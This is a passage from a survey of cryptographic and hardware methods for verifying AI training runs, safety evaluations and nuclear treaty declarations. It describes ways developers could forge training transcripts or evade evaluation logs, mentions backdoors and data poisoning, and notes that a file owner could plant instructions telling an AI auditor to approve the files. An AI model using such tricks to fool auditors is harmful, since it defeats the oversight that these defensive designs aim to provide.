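Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype on two fine-tuning jobs. One adapted BERT, a small language model from 2018. The other adapted rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, built on two models of about two billion parameters each. Recording added less than 8% to the training time in every test, mostly from writing the records. The time needed to check a model grew in proportion to its size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half.

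Spoczynski and colleagues call these results preliminary and plan fuller benchmarks. The figure is weak evidence about the largest runs, which spread the work over thousands of AI chips. Atlas protected data moving between the main processor and the AI chips, but attesting the chips themselves was still a problem, and training across several protected machines was left for future work.

### Whom Atlas trusts

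Atlas treats the cloud company, the model hub and the model's developer as possible attackers, but it trusts the transparency service, which runs the log. It uses the same kind of tree as Certificate Transparency, which was designed to catch a dishonest log operator, but its design includes no witnesses to check the operator.

Spoczynski and colleagues expect both model vendors and independent parties to run these services. A vendor that ran its own could mount a split-view attack on a regulator. This may be easy to fix, because the newer version of Rekor supports witnesses. However, Atlas can keep a separate tree for each stage of the work, and witnesses would then have to follow every tree.

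Atlas also assumes that the protected hardware works and leaves physical attacks out of scope. That exclusion is awkward for a system meant to guard against cloud companies, because TEE.fail, a physical attack published eight months later, works against the Intel technology that the prototype uses.

According to the paper, the record can be used to detect undeclared inputs and deliberate omissions. This is plausible for training inside Atlas. But a developer could train a model on forbidden data elsewhere and then bring it into Atlas as the starting model for a harmless fine-tuning job. The chain would be valid, and it would begin with a model whose origin nobody had recorded. A verifier could refuse such models, but that would rule out nearly every model that exists today.

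### A TPM prototype and an internet draft

Seven months before Atlas, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, and the start-up Mithril Security published a prototype called AICert. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) explains that the machine hashes its firmware, boot software and important system files when it starts, and the TPM holds the results. After fine-tuning, the TPM certifies a record that ties the new weights to this software, the training procedure and the data.

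AICert was a proof of concept that covered only fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's Azure cloud. No third party had audited it, and nobody had tested how well it resisted attack. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning had introduced no backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off), but they also list detecting poisoned models and data as an unsolved problem. The certificate can show which data went into fine-tuning, but somebody still has to examine that data.

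In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes a longer chain of signed records that extends to each answer a model gives. The developer signs the Merkle root of the training documents, then signs the hash of the weights together with a reference to that root. Further signed records cover quantized copies and each deployment. Finally, the server signs every answer, so a customer could trace it to a particular set of weights.

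The proposal is useful for quantized models, whose hashes never match the original's, because its record lists each layer's hash before and after quantization, along with the size of the rounding errors. Unusually large errors in one layer could be a sign of tampering.

The link between data and weights is much weaker than in Atlas, because the developer writes the reference to the training data into the record and no hardware confirms that the training used that data. The draft also doesn't require a public log. Sharif acknowledges that an intruder who steals the provider's main key can forge the whole chain. The provider could presumably also sign a new history.

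Sharif submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical specifications for the internet and lets anyone submit a draft. He is the only author, and the draft is marked as work in progress. Its expiry date was 2 October 2026, so it has lapsed unless a newer version has replaced it.

### Fingerprints from the chips

Atlas, AICert and Sharif's draft only record work that a developer chooses to put through them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) instead proposes monitoring the chips used for training. Shavit considers how a government could detect that someone had broken agreed rules by training a model at or above the scale of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The paper gives a high-level design and lists its unsolved problems.

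Large models do not fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds part of the weights and updates it at every step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments and copies that part of the weights to storage that the owner controls. The firmware then hashes the copy and stores the hash where only the firmware can write. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

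Alternatively, the chip could send the hash to a server that the inspectors trust and wait for a receipt before it resumes work. A witnessed transparency log could do the same job without the inspectors having to trust whoever runs the server.

Inspectors pick chips at random and examine them on site or at a neutral location. They check that the serial number is the one they asked for, which also shows that the owner has not secretly sold the chip. They read the stored hashes and look for physical tampering. For each hash, the owner must provide the matching weights and a training transcript, which records the data, settings and checkpoints that led to those weights.

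Shavit wanted physical inspections because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features. He expected most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would see. TEE.fail gives some reason to doubt this, since an owner might be able to remove the attack device before an inspection.

The firmware also has to detect when to take a snapshot. The same chips run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell these jobs from training. He expected that owners would have to exempt some of their chips until someone found a reliable method.

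### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If a fraction *q* of the registered chips took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors check *s* chips at random, the chance of picking at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*.

If 1% of chips are misused and inspectors check 300, the chance of finding at least one misused chip is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For a given fraction of misused chips, the total number of chips hardly matters. But if only 0.1% were misused, 300 checks would find one 26% of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

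Shavit's version also allows for chips that took part but recorded nothing. If a chip takes *f* snapshots a day on average, the chance that it took at least one in *T* days is 1 − e^(−*fT*). At one snapshot every ten days, which Shavit assumes, this is 95% after a month. Training PaLM, a Google model from 2022, took the equivalent of 29,600 days on one NVIDIA H100 chip. An owner of 100,000 such chips could do that in a month with about 990 of them, or about 1%, and 300 inspections would have about a 94% chance of catching the run. Finishing faster would not help the owner, because a ten-day run would take three times as many chips.

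Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. The two Chinchilla rows are projections of larger models.

| Training run | Computing operations | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla-280B | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
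| Chinchilla-1T | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Large runs are much easier to catch because they occupy more chips. As chips get faster, a run of a given size needs fewer of them, so inspectors have to check more chips to catch it. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that catching runs of about 10²⁵ operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 people. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

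The most important assumption behind these figures is that every chip is on the register. Inspectors cannot pick an unregistered chip, so if a forbidden run used only unregistered chips, they could examine every registered one and find nothing. Shavit proposed registering chips at the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or less, the kind used for efficient training. But manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. An agreement between rival states would also have to deal with chips that one side had deliberately kept off the register.

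The calculation also assumes that the owner cannot influence which chips the inspectors choose, and that each chosen chip holds an accurate snapshot or shows signs of tampering. Several owners could divide a forbidden run so that each used only a tiny share of its chips. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one pool, which requires many more inspections and is practical only for the largest runs. Finally, a snapshot taken before a run reaches the legal limit does not show a violation. The guarantee therefore applies only to runs at least twice as large as the limit, although governments could set a lower limit to compensate.

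### Checking a training transcript

A hash from a chip proves that the chip held certain weights, but not where they came from. A dishonest developer could lie about their origin, most crudely by claiming that they were the random starting values and that no training had yet taken place. Shavit left open how to detect false transcripts. Later in 2023, he, Choi and Duvenaud proposed a set of tests meant to establish that the checkpoints came from real training on the declared data, and that no other dataset could explain them equally well.

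The developer has to prepare for this before training starts. It hashes each of its documents *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, joins the hashes, adds a random number *r* and hashes the result:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*d*ₙ) ‖ *r*)

The seed *s* determines both the starting weights and the order of the training documents. Changing one character of one document changes the seed, and so the whole order. The developer therefore cannot train on one dataset and later construct a harmless one that fits the same checkpoints.

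The auditor can then test whether the model read each batch of documents when the transcript claims it did. Language models predict a document unusually well just after training on it, and the effect fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = (average loss on unseen documents) − (loss on *d*),

where the loss measures how badly the model with weights *W* predicts a text. If the transcript is honest, *M* for each batch should peak at the checkpoint saved directly after it. Checking 1% of the documents was enough to see the pattern. The researchers put the cost of their new tests at 1.3% of the computing power of the original run, assuming that running a model is three times cheaper than training it.

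The auditor also measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints. If the weights jump suddenly or a batch fails the memory test, the auditor repeats the training for that segment from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results, allowing for hardware noise. The 1.3% does not include this repetition.

### Forgeries that the tests catch and miss

Choi and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 1,000, and forged transcripts in several ways.

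| Forgery | Do the tests catch it? |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | Yes. The weights jump at the join, and the model has no memory of the earlier documents |
| Inventing intermediate checkpoints to hide such a jump | Yes. The invented checkpoints fail the memory test |
| Skipping 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared documents | Yes. The memory test flags the segment, and retraining can confirm it |
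| Adding 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% of computer code, to one segment | Yes, by the jump in weights and by retraining. The memory test sees nothing |
| Adding a modest amount of undeclared data to a few segments | No |
| Making small direct changes to the weights | No |

The memory test cannot detect additions because the auditor has no copy of the undeclared documents to test. Retraining can detect them, but only if the auditor picks the right segment. Choi and colleagues concede that their method cannot yet find copyrighted works or planted backdoors. Sharif's draft cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a language model of any size, and these tests would not detect an addition that small.

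A developer could also combine forgeries, for example by replacing some declared documents with undeclared ones so that the weights move by about the expected amount. The memory test might still detect the missing documents, but Choi and colleagues did not test combinations. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as a gap and adds that the protocol covers only language models. It also notes that researchers had used forgeries that took little compute to break earlier methods of proving that a training run took place.

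The tests do not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The training data does not exist until the model produces it, so the developer cannot hash it beforehand to fix the seed. This is a serious limitation because reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training leading models. A developer could fix a new seed for each batch of data as it arrives, but Choi and colleagues propose this only for large batches completed before training on them begins.

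### Re-running parts of the run

Later work has mostly focused on repeating selected parts of the training. Random selection works well for chips, because a large run leaves traces on many of them, but badly for glued transcripts, where the only false segment is the join. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats ten at random, the chance of hitting the join is 1%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore recommends extra rules that exclude such joins. The check on weight changes also helps, since it takes little enough compute to apply to every segment.

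*SciCheck* (2026) shows how a public record can make random checks fair. The researcher who trains the model divides the run into segments and saves the weights and the list of data for each. At the end of every epoch, a full pass through the data, the researcher hashes these files into a Merkle tree and publishes the root on a ledger. A random value generated afterwards, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, determines which segments the checker will repeat. The researcher therefore cannot prepare honest files for those segments alone. After the draw, the researcher can delete the files for the other segments, which saves a great deal of storage. A large language model may be trained on most of its data only once, so its developer would have to publish roots more often than once per epoch.

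*PoTS* (2025) proposes checking steps during training, so that an auditor can stop a poisoned run early. It reports that its checks greatly reduced the success of backdoor attacks even when up to 10% of the training data contained triggers. Checking a step takes a third as long as training it, so checking every step would add about a third to the run's computing time.

*ReplayAudit* suggests a similar overhead. Its test fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, training only a small set of added weights. The researchers planted three faults, including a false report of the loss at step 19 and a skipped update at step 51. A replay aimed at those two steps rejected both, but the randomly sampled audit did not include step 51. Training took 363 seconds and the audit about 145, or 40% as long. Some of that overhead may be specific to such a short run on a chip shared with another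 program.

Repeating any part of a run requires the developer's data, code and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this a major downside and warns that a government might guard such information as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Shavit suggested that developers hand over only hashes at first and open the files later, inside a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster would report only whether the checks had succeeded.

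## Recording safety evaluations

Even a perfect record of a training run would not show how the finished model behaves, so developers and outside testers run safety evaluations before a release. These measure, for example, how often the model helps with a cyberattack. When the developer publishes the results, it in effect claims that the model it deploys is the one that passed.

A developer's claim that its model passed a safety evaluation can be false in several ways. The developer may have tested one model and deployed another, moved the pass mark after seeing the score, or repeated the test until the model passed. A log can help against all three, but only if the developer logs the right items, most of them before the test begins.

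### The plan and the result

Each run needs two entries: a plan beforehand and a result afterwards.

| Item | Entry | What the developer could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Plan | Credit the score to a different model |
| Hash of the settings, including the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) and any safety filters | Plan | Test with strict instructions and deploy with loose ones |
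| Salted commitment to the test set | Plan | Drop the questions that the model failed |
| Hash of the evaluation code, including the scoring program | Plan | Change what counts as a failure |
| Number of runs and the pass mark | Plan | Stop when the score looks good |
| Salted commitment to the full transcript | Result | Misreport the score without leaving anything to check it against |
| Score, and the number of the plan it belongs to | Result | Attach a good score to another plan |

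The test set and the transcript need salted commitments because they may contain dangerous material, such as working attack code.

The scoring program can change the conclusion of a safety evaluation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines how a model's measured safety depends on its scaffold, the software around the model. It finds that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect of the scaffold or reverse it. The paper identifies 29 choices that could vary in an analysis. If each had only two options, there would be more than 500 million possible analyses, and a developer who chose among them after seeing the data could probably find a flattering one.

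Researchers in other fields register their plans in advance so that reviewers can tell a prediction from an explanation invented afterwards. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues do not require this, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls the practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Proposals to introduce it differ mainly in timing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the kinds of harm, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before the deployment decision. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for a publicly verifiable plan written before the evaluators built the test. A witnessed log would suit both proposals because it dates its entries.

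### Twenty tries and one pass

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can fail a test in the morning and pass it in the afternoon. Suppose a model passes one run in ten. If the developer runs the test 20 times and publishes only a pass, the chance that it has at least one to publish is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

A model that passes a safety evaluation in one run out of ten has a 95% chance of passing at least once in 29 tries. Even a model that passes one run in a hundred has a 63% chance of at least one pass in 100 tries. In either case, the developer could publish a genuine pass and leave out the failed runs.

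A model's score can vary enough between runs to change whether it passes a safety test. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed language model on the same kind of test in three machine set-ups, with 500 prompts each time. It gave toxic answers to 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of the prompts, and they attribute such differences to random sampling. With a limit of 1.8%, the model would have failed twice and passed once.

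If the developer has to log a plan before each run, the log will contain a plan for each of the twenty tries. The plans should be numbered consecutively, and each should include the hash of the one before it, so that a missing plan leaves a visible gap. Each should also include a deadline for its result. A regulator who sees a pass for plan 14 can then look up the other nineteen and ask about any that have no result.

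Evaluation runs should be numbered consecutively across all versions of a product, because a developer could otherwise train the model a little more after each failure and restart the count at one. A run that crashes or that the developer abandons should count as a failure unless the developer can show otherwise. Clinical trials have a similar rule, called intention-to-treat, under which patients who stop taking a drug still count in the group assigned to it.

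### Rehearsing on an unlogged copy

A developer could copy the weights to a machine that logs nothing and practise the test there. This is of limited help when the result depends on luck, because a model with a one-in-ten chance of passing still has that chance on the single logged run, however many times the developer rehearses.

That holds only if the developer cannot control the random choices. A developer who picks the seed, the number that determines those choices, can try different seeds until one gives the desired result and then write it into the plan. The seed should therefore come from a value that nobody knows until the plan is in the log, which is how SciCheck picks the training segments to repeat.

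Rehearsal also lets a developer try several tests in private and log a plan only for the one its model passes, or train the model on the questions until it passes. No seed can prevent either. In both cases the logged pass would be real, but an outsider could learn little from it about the model's safety.

An agreement could forbid unlogged evaluations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes something similar for research, with high-risk organisations registering their plans with a verification authority. If forbidden research still takes place, either the authority misclassified the plan or somebody evaded registration, which is "itself a flagrant violation". Forbidding unlogged evaluations would remove the excuse of an honest mistake, but it would not help anyone find a hidden machine running them.

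*Auditor in a Box* describes a prototype for audits between parties that distrust each other. It separates a positive commitment (proof that the agreed check ran) from a negative one (proof that nothing else is going on). Protected hardware can supply the positive commitment. For the negative one, the proposal relies on a human auditor with access to the developer's whole system, who returns periodically to confirm that the checks are still connected to it. The scheme therefore still needs a trusted intermediary, though one with less to do on each visit.

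### Testing inside protected hardware

A logged score is still only the developer's word about what happened in the run. Attestation can replace some of that trust, and it can also settle a dispute about secrets. The developer does not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor does not want to hand over its questions, because the developer could train on them. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, both send their files to protected hardware on somebody else's servers:

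1. The hardware creates an encryption key and attests to the software it is running. Each side checks the attestation, then encrypts its files so that only this hardware can read them.
2. The hardware runs the auditor's code on the model in a sealed-off area and produces a single overall score.
3. An attestation ties the score to the hashes of the weights, the code and the test set, and goes into a transparency log.
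4. When a user later sends a request, a protected server fetches the logged record and stops if its own model has a different hash. The answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the request, the answer and the score.

The fourth step connects the tested model to the deployed one, which a log entry alone cannot do. The auditor also has to resend its questions for each run so it can count the attempts.

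The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's protected hardware, with the model compressed to fit. In the results below, a token is a unit of text, usually part of a word.

| | Protected processor | Same number of cores, unprotected | Same hourly price, unprotected | AI chip, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
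| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of an AI chip, but this ratio matches the unprotected processor. By their own prices, the protected version costs about 48 times as much. A test that generates a million tokens would take one protected machine about six days, against an hour and a half on the AI chip. Most of the extra cost comes from using an ordinary processor, since protection itself only roughly doubles the price. They expect AI chips with built-in protection to cut the overhead to about five times, but they had not built that version. When they wrote, a protected model could not be spread over several chips, which the largest models require.

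In an optional first step, the hardware compresses the model and attests that the small copy came from the full model. The developer can then deploy the full model and cite the small copy's score, although the design is meant to ensure that a reported score comes from the deployed model. The attestation doesn't prove that the two models behave alike, and their general-knowledge scores differ by several points. Some of that difference comes from a shorter limit on how much text the compressed model could take in.

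All of this depends on the hardware, which has the same weaknesses as Apple's servers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can rely on the attestation it trusts. But this puts the secret weights and questions on every vendor's hardware, and a flaw in any one vendor's could leak them.

### Hidden rubrics and an AI as auditor

A public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications has much the same problem. It wants to hide the model and scoring rubric from applicants, who might otherwise tailor their applications to the model, but it owes them proof that it applied the same rules to everyone. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that, when the agency adopts its policy, it sign a manifest containing hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template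 and software, and record the manifest in a transparency log before scoring starts.

Protected hardware then produces a signed bundle for each application, containing a timestamp and the hashes of the original file, the cleaned-up text, the full input and the output. An appeals board can compare the bundle with the manifest to confirm that the declared set-up processed the application and that nobody altered the score afterwards. The manifest covers the instructions as well as the weights, which is the useful idea for safety evaluations.

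The design has gaps that a safety evaluator would also have to deal with. Software outside the protected hardware cleans up each application to remove hidden instructions, such as white text on a white page, so the board has to check separately that this step removed nothing important. The bundle has no attempt number, so the agency could score an application repeatedly and file the result it preferred. Bicakci warns that an agency that keeps its own manifest has a conflict of interest, and would prefer an independent body to keep it. Bicakci did not measure costs.

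Some questions about an evaluation have no numerical answer, such as whether the test code does what the published report describes. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, gives such questions to a language model inside protected hardware. The owner of the private files first commits to a list of their hashes. The model then reads the files it needs and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each exchange between the model and the owner extends a chain of hashes,

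*H*ᵢ = *H*(*H*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *q*ᵢ ‖ *a*ᵢ),

where *q*ᵢ is the model's request for a file or search and *a*ᵢ is what the owner supplied. Both sides sign the chain, so neither can later deny what the model saw. One of four answers carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions reveals at most 80 bits, too little to copy out a 256-bit key.

Rowstron tried this on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. An audit of five questions took 20 to 85 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the language model. When the code was paired with a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system always answered correctly that the code did not implement the paper and had not produced its results. It was less consistent on three matters of judgement, such as whether the code was of production quality, and 18 of those 63 answers changed between two experiments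 on the same code. An owner who could repeat the audit in private would have the same advantage as the developer with twenty tries, so audits by AI need numbered plans too.

The evidence for security is weaker. Rowstron only emulated the protected hardware, and the version he tested sent file contents to an outside AI company's model. The owner could also plant instructions in the files telling the model to approve them. The hash chain does not prevent this, but it preserves the planted text, signed by the owner, as evidence for anyone who becomes suspicious and can see the files.

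*Auditor in a Box* also puts a language model in protected hardware, but has both parties sign the exact prompts and code beforehand. An append-only ledger records the signatures, verdicts and any appeals, but not the underlying data. The prototype demonstrates the full procedure but not its security, because at the time of writing anybody could log in as either party.

### Secret test sets

Keeping test questions secret prevents developers from training on them but also keeps outsiders from judging their quality. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies keep unpublished test sets under controlled access. Such a body could log a salted commitment to each set before using it and open the commitment when it retires the set. Anyone could then read the questions the models were given and confirm that the body had not made the test easier for a favoured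 company.

If the evaluating body sends its questions to a developer's ordinary servers, the developer can read and store them, so they are no longer secret after one use. Running the test in protected hardware avoids this. *Hashmarks* describes a different method for testing dangerous knowledge, modelled on how websites check passwords. Experts publish the questions with hashes of the answers instead of the dangerous answers themselves, and the developer hashes its model's answers to see whether they match.

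The method needs answers with one exact spelling, such as a number or a chemical name. If there are few plausible answers, an outsider can find the right one by guessing. A deliberately slow hash function makes each guess take longer. At a minute per guess, one processor core would need nearly two years to make a million guesses, but an attacker with thousands of cores would need hours.

### Tests that never repeat exactly

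If a developer opens its commitment to a transcript, an auditor can rerun the scoring program on the text and should get the logged score. Rerunning the model is harder because random sampling and rounding differences between chips produce a new text with a new hash, even when the developer is honest. The auditor therefore has to compare failure rates instead of hashes.

Small tests make this comparison weak. If the log shows failures in 2.4% of 500 prompts and the auditor's rerun finds 4%, the difference could easily be chance. With 5,000 prompts in each run, the same difference would be strong evidence that the model, the settings or the record had changed. The plan should therefore specify enough prompts for a later check to distinguish a real change from chance. Developers could also remove the randomness by fixing the seed and the order of the arithmetic, or give evidence that a particular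 model produced a particular output. *AViD Workshop 2026* presents this second approach, verifiable inference, as a testing ground for AI verification more generally.

Tests of agents, which use tools and act over many steps, are even harder to repeat, because the websites and programs they use change too. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that seals the record of an agent's run with a signature, a timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. To replay a run, it feeds the stored model responses back in instead of calling the model again. In ten test scenarios the replay never called a live model, but only two of the ten runs that used tools finished, because the software did not substitute the tools' responses as well. It recorded every expected call to a model or an external tool, but on average only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that each scenario should have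 produced, so a "full transcript" of an agent's run may be incomplete. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also warns that whoever holds the signing key can seal a false record, and no later check would detect it.

### Same weights, different system

A developer can change how a model behaves without touching its weights, for example by rewriting the system prompt, switching off a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or connecting the model to new tools. These changes don't alter the hash of the weights, so a log that recorded only that hash would still appear to support test results from before the change.

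Bicakci's manifest suggests the remedy of hashing the whole configuration and logging a new entry whenever any part changes. Developers may adjust prompts and filters often, so the rules would also have to say which changes require a new test. The rules could not cover everything, because business customers write their own instructions for the models they rent and nobody can test every combination in advance.

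Publishing a system's parts does not show what is running. When the social network X published its recommendation algorithm's code, it left out the weightings that decide which posts get priority. According to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the live system probably also uses a specialised model instead of the Grok model the company released.

A developer could make its published safety results checkable in three steps. First, it would include an identity hash in the name of each version in service, because a label such as "Model 4.5" can otherwise refer to different models on different days. Second, it would use protected hardware to record the safety tests behind the published results, with complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation. Third, it would place an identical copy of the model in escrow with a third party, which would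 release it on terms fixed in advance, for instance once public models are at least as capable in every area of risk. Anyone could then hash the released model, compare the hash with the logged identity and rerun the tests.

The escrow is the weakest part. The largest models run on custom infrastructure, so moving one to a third party's machines would be difficult. The third party would also have to be trusted and would attract thieves. Leaving the copy with the developer avoids both problems, but the developer could then lose it or refuse to hand it over, and the log would show only that the developer had broken a promise. The release might also come years after the model had done any harm.

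Other objections concern the protected hardware, known as a trusted execution environment (TEE). In the discussion of *On TEEs for Privacy Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, one reader pointed out that companies had spent decades using this technology against their own customers, and wrote that "Nothing good can be built on this foundation." The history is a fair warning, although here the hardware would restrain the developer, not the customer. Another reader thought it only "marginally helpful" for governments to know where the giant data centres are and what code they run. That objection is harder to answer, because an attestation that the approved model is running gives no more assurance of safety than the test that led to its approval.

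## Hashed declarations in nuclear arms control

Evaluators can use a salted commitment to keep test questions secret and later show what they were. Arms-control researchers have proposed the same method for the full list of a country's nuclear weapons and their locations. Inspectors need this list to check that the country has kept to a limit on warheads, but a rival can use it to plan an attack.

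In June 1995 the United States proposed that it and Russia confidentially exchange figures on their warheads and nuclear material, but Russia declined to discuss the draft. The National Academies' *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of an American study from 2005, describes a deadlock in which governments will exchange detailed lists only once they trust each other, but struggle to build that trust without exchanging lists. It suggests that each state hand over a complete declaration in sealed form early on and open parts of it later. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, notes that the physicist Richard Garwin had already proposed in 1990 using commitments to declare NATO and Soviet conventional forces.

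### A tree that covers the map

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) turns the sealed declaration into a Merkle tree, with North Korea as the example. A grid of 151,200 points, about one per square mile, is laid over the country, and each point has its own leaf in the tree.

A point's coordinates determine the path to its leaf. The south-east corner of the grid is 420 steps east and 360 steps south of the starting point. In binary these numbers are 110100100 and 101101000, which are joined to make an 18-digit key. Each digit gives the branch to take at one level of the tree. The leaf holds a commitment to the record of the site at that point or, if there is no site, a commitment to nothing. Philippe and colleagues expected North Korea to have 100 to 200 sites to declare, so more than 99% of the leaves would be empty.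 At the start of negotiations the state publishes only the root, which would fit on a slip of paper.

The National Academies had described a simpler version with one hash per warhead. Counting the hashes reveals the number of warheads unless the state adds dummy records. The grid hides the number of sites because every point has a leaf, whether or not anything is there. It also lets a state prove that a place is absent from its declaration, much as Meiklejohn and colleagues wanted to prove that articles were absent from training data.

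### Guessing an unsalted record

Suppose a state publishes a plain hash of the record for each of its 5,000 warheads, and each record contains only a serial number from 1 to 5,000 and one of 100 sites that satellites have already found. There are 5,000 × 100 = 500,000 possible records. A rival can hash all of them in about a second on an ordinary computer, compare the results with the published hashes, and learn where every warhead is.

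A salted commitment, which hashes each record together with a secret random value, prevents others from working out the record by trying every possible combination. Making the records longer isn't enough. Adding ten possible weapon types and four possible statuses raises the number of combinations to 20 million, which still takes only seconds to try.

Like the tree of training data, the Merkle tree needs salt. Without it, all empty leaves would have the same hash, so a rival could compute the hash of an entirely empty block of the map and check whether it appeared in the inclusion proof. One hash in each proof covers half the tree, so opening a single site might reveal that the other half of the grid contained no sites.

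### One inspection, step by step

Philippe and colleagues imagine a freeze in which North Korea has stopped making weapons material and agreed not to move weapons between sites. Suppose one of its storage sites holds 12 warheads and four missiles.

1. The inspecting side supplies a random number. North Korea writes an inner message with the site's inventory (12 warheads, four missiles, and the quantities and composition of the uranium and plutonium). It then writes an outer message containing the inspectors' random number, a secret one of its own, the type of site, its coordinates and status, and the hash of the inner message.
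2. It hashes the outer message, places the result in the leaf for those coordinates, does the same for every other point on the map, and publishes the root.
3. When negotiations have advanced far enough, North Korea hands over the outer message and the 18 hashes of the inclusion proof. The inspectors compute their way up to the published root. They now know that there is a storage site at this location, but not what it contains.
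4. Shortly before the visit, North Korea hands over the inner message. The inspectors hash it and compare the result with the hash in the outer message.
5. At the site, the inspectors count the weapons and compare them with the inventory. They can attach a unique tag to each one so that they will recognise it later.

North Korea's random number prevents others from guessing the message. The inspectors' random number shows that the commitment was made after they chose the number, so North Korea cannot present an old record as current. The inner message also needs its own secret number, because the outer message reveals the inner message's hash and an inventory of a dozen warheads is easy to guess.

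Under the National Academies' inspection procedure, nobody at the facility may move a weapon or open a bunker until the inspection ends. The inspectors choose a bunker only after this standstill begins. Staff may drape the weapons to hide their design. The inspectors match serial numbers with the declaration and use neutron detectors to check that other containers don't hold weapons. The detectors might miss a weapon that contains uranium but no plutonium, because uranium emits few neutrons. If the inspectors find a weapon without a valid serial number or tag, they have strong evidence of a violation, even without knowing how many weapons the state has in total.

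### Who chooses the site

As with Shavit's AI chips, inspectors can learn a lot from a few visits if they choose the sites at random. In the National Academies' example, a state declares 5,000 weapons in 500 bunkers but secretly keeps twice the declared number of weapons in 100 of them. Inspectors who visit ten bunkers at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one of those 100.

Philippe and colleagues recognise that North Korea might prefer to choose the inspection order and start with sites the United States already knows about. That would make the scheme easier to accept, but the 90% figure would no longer apply, because a dishonest state would show its accurate entries first. Ten successful inspections would then provide little evidence about the other 490 bunkers.

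UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, describes how a state could limit its long-range missiles without a treaty partner. The state would publish a cryptographically protected declaration of its silos. A public source of random numbers would select some of them, so neither side would have to choose, and satellites would confirm that those declared empty were empty. This works for silos because satellites can see them, but checking warheads in a bunker still requires a visit.

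### What the state gives up by publishing the root

Without the escrow, a state could release its declaration in instalments and adjust the later ones based on what it learned from earlier inspections. If a defector revealed a hidden depot, for instance, the state could add the depot to its next instalment and claim it had always meant to do so. Once the root is public, the state cannot change the leaf for that location, which already contains either the depot or nothing. The state therefore has to decide whether to lie before it learns how much the inspectors know.

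The verifying side also accepts a limit, because the declaring state can stop opening entries at any time. If negotiations collapsed, the United States would have only the entries it had seen and a root that revealed nothing about the rest. Philippe and colleagues consider the option to stop essential, because North Korea would not otherwise hand over a complete declaration.

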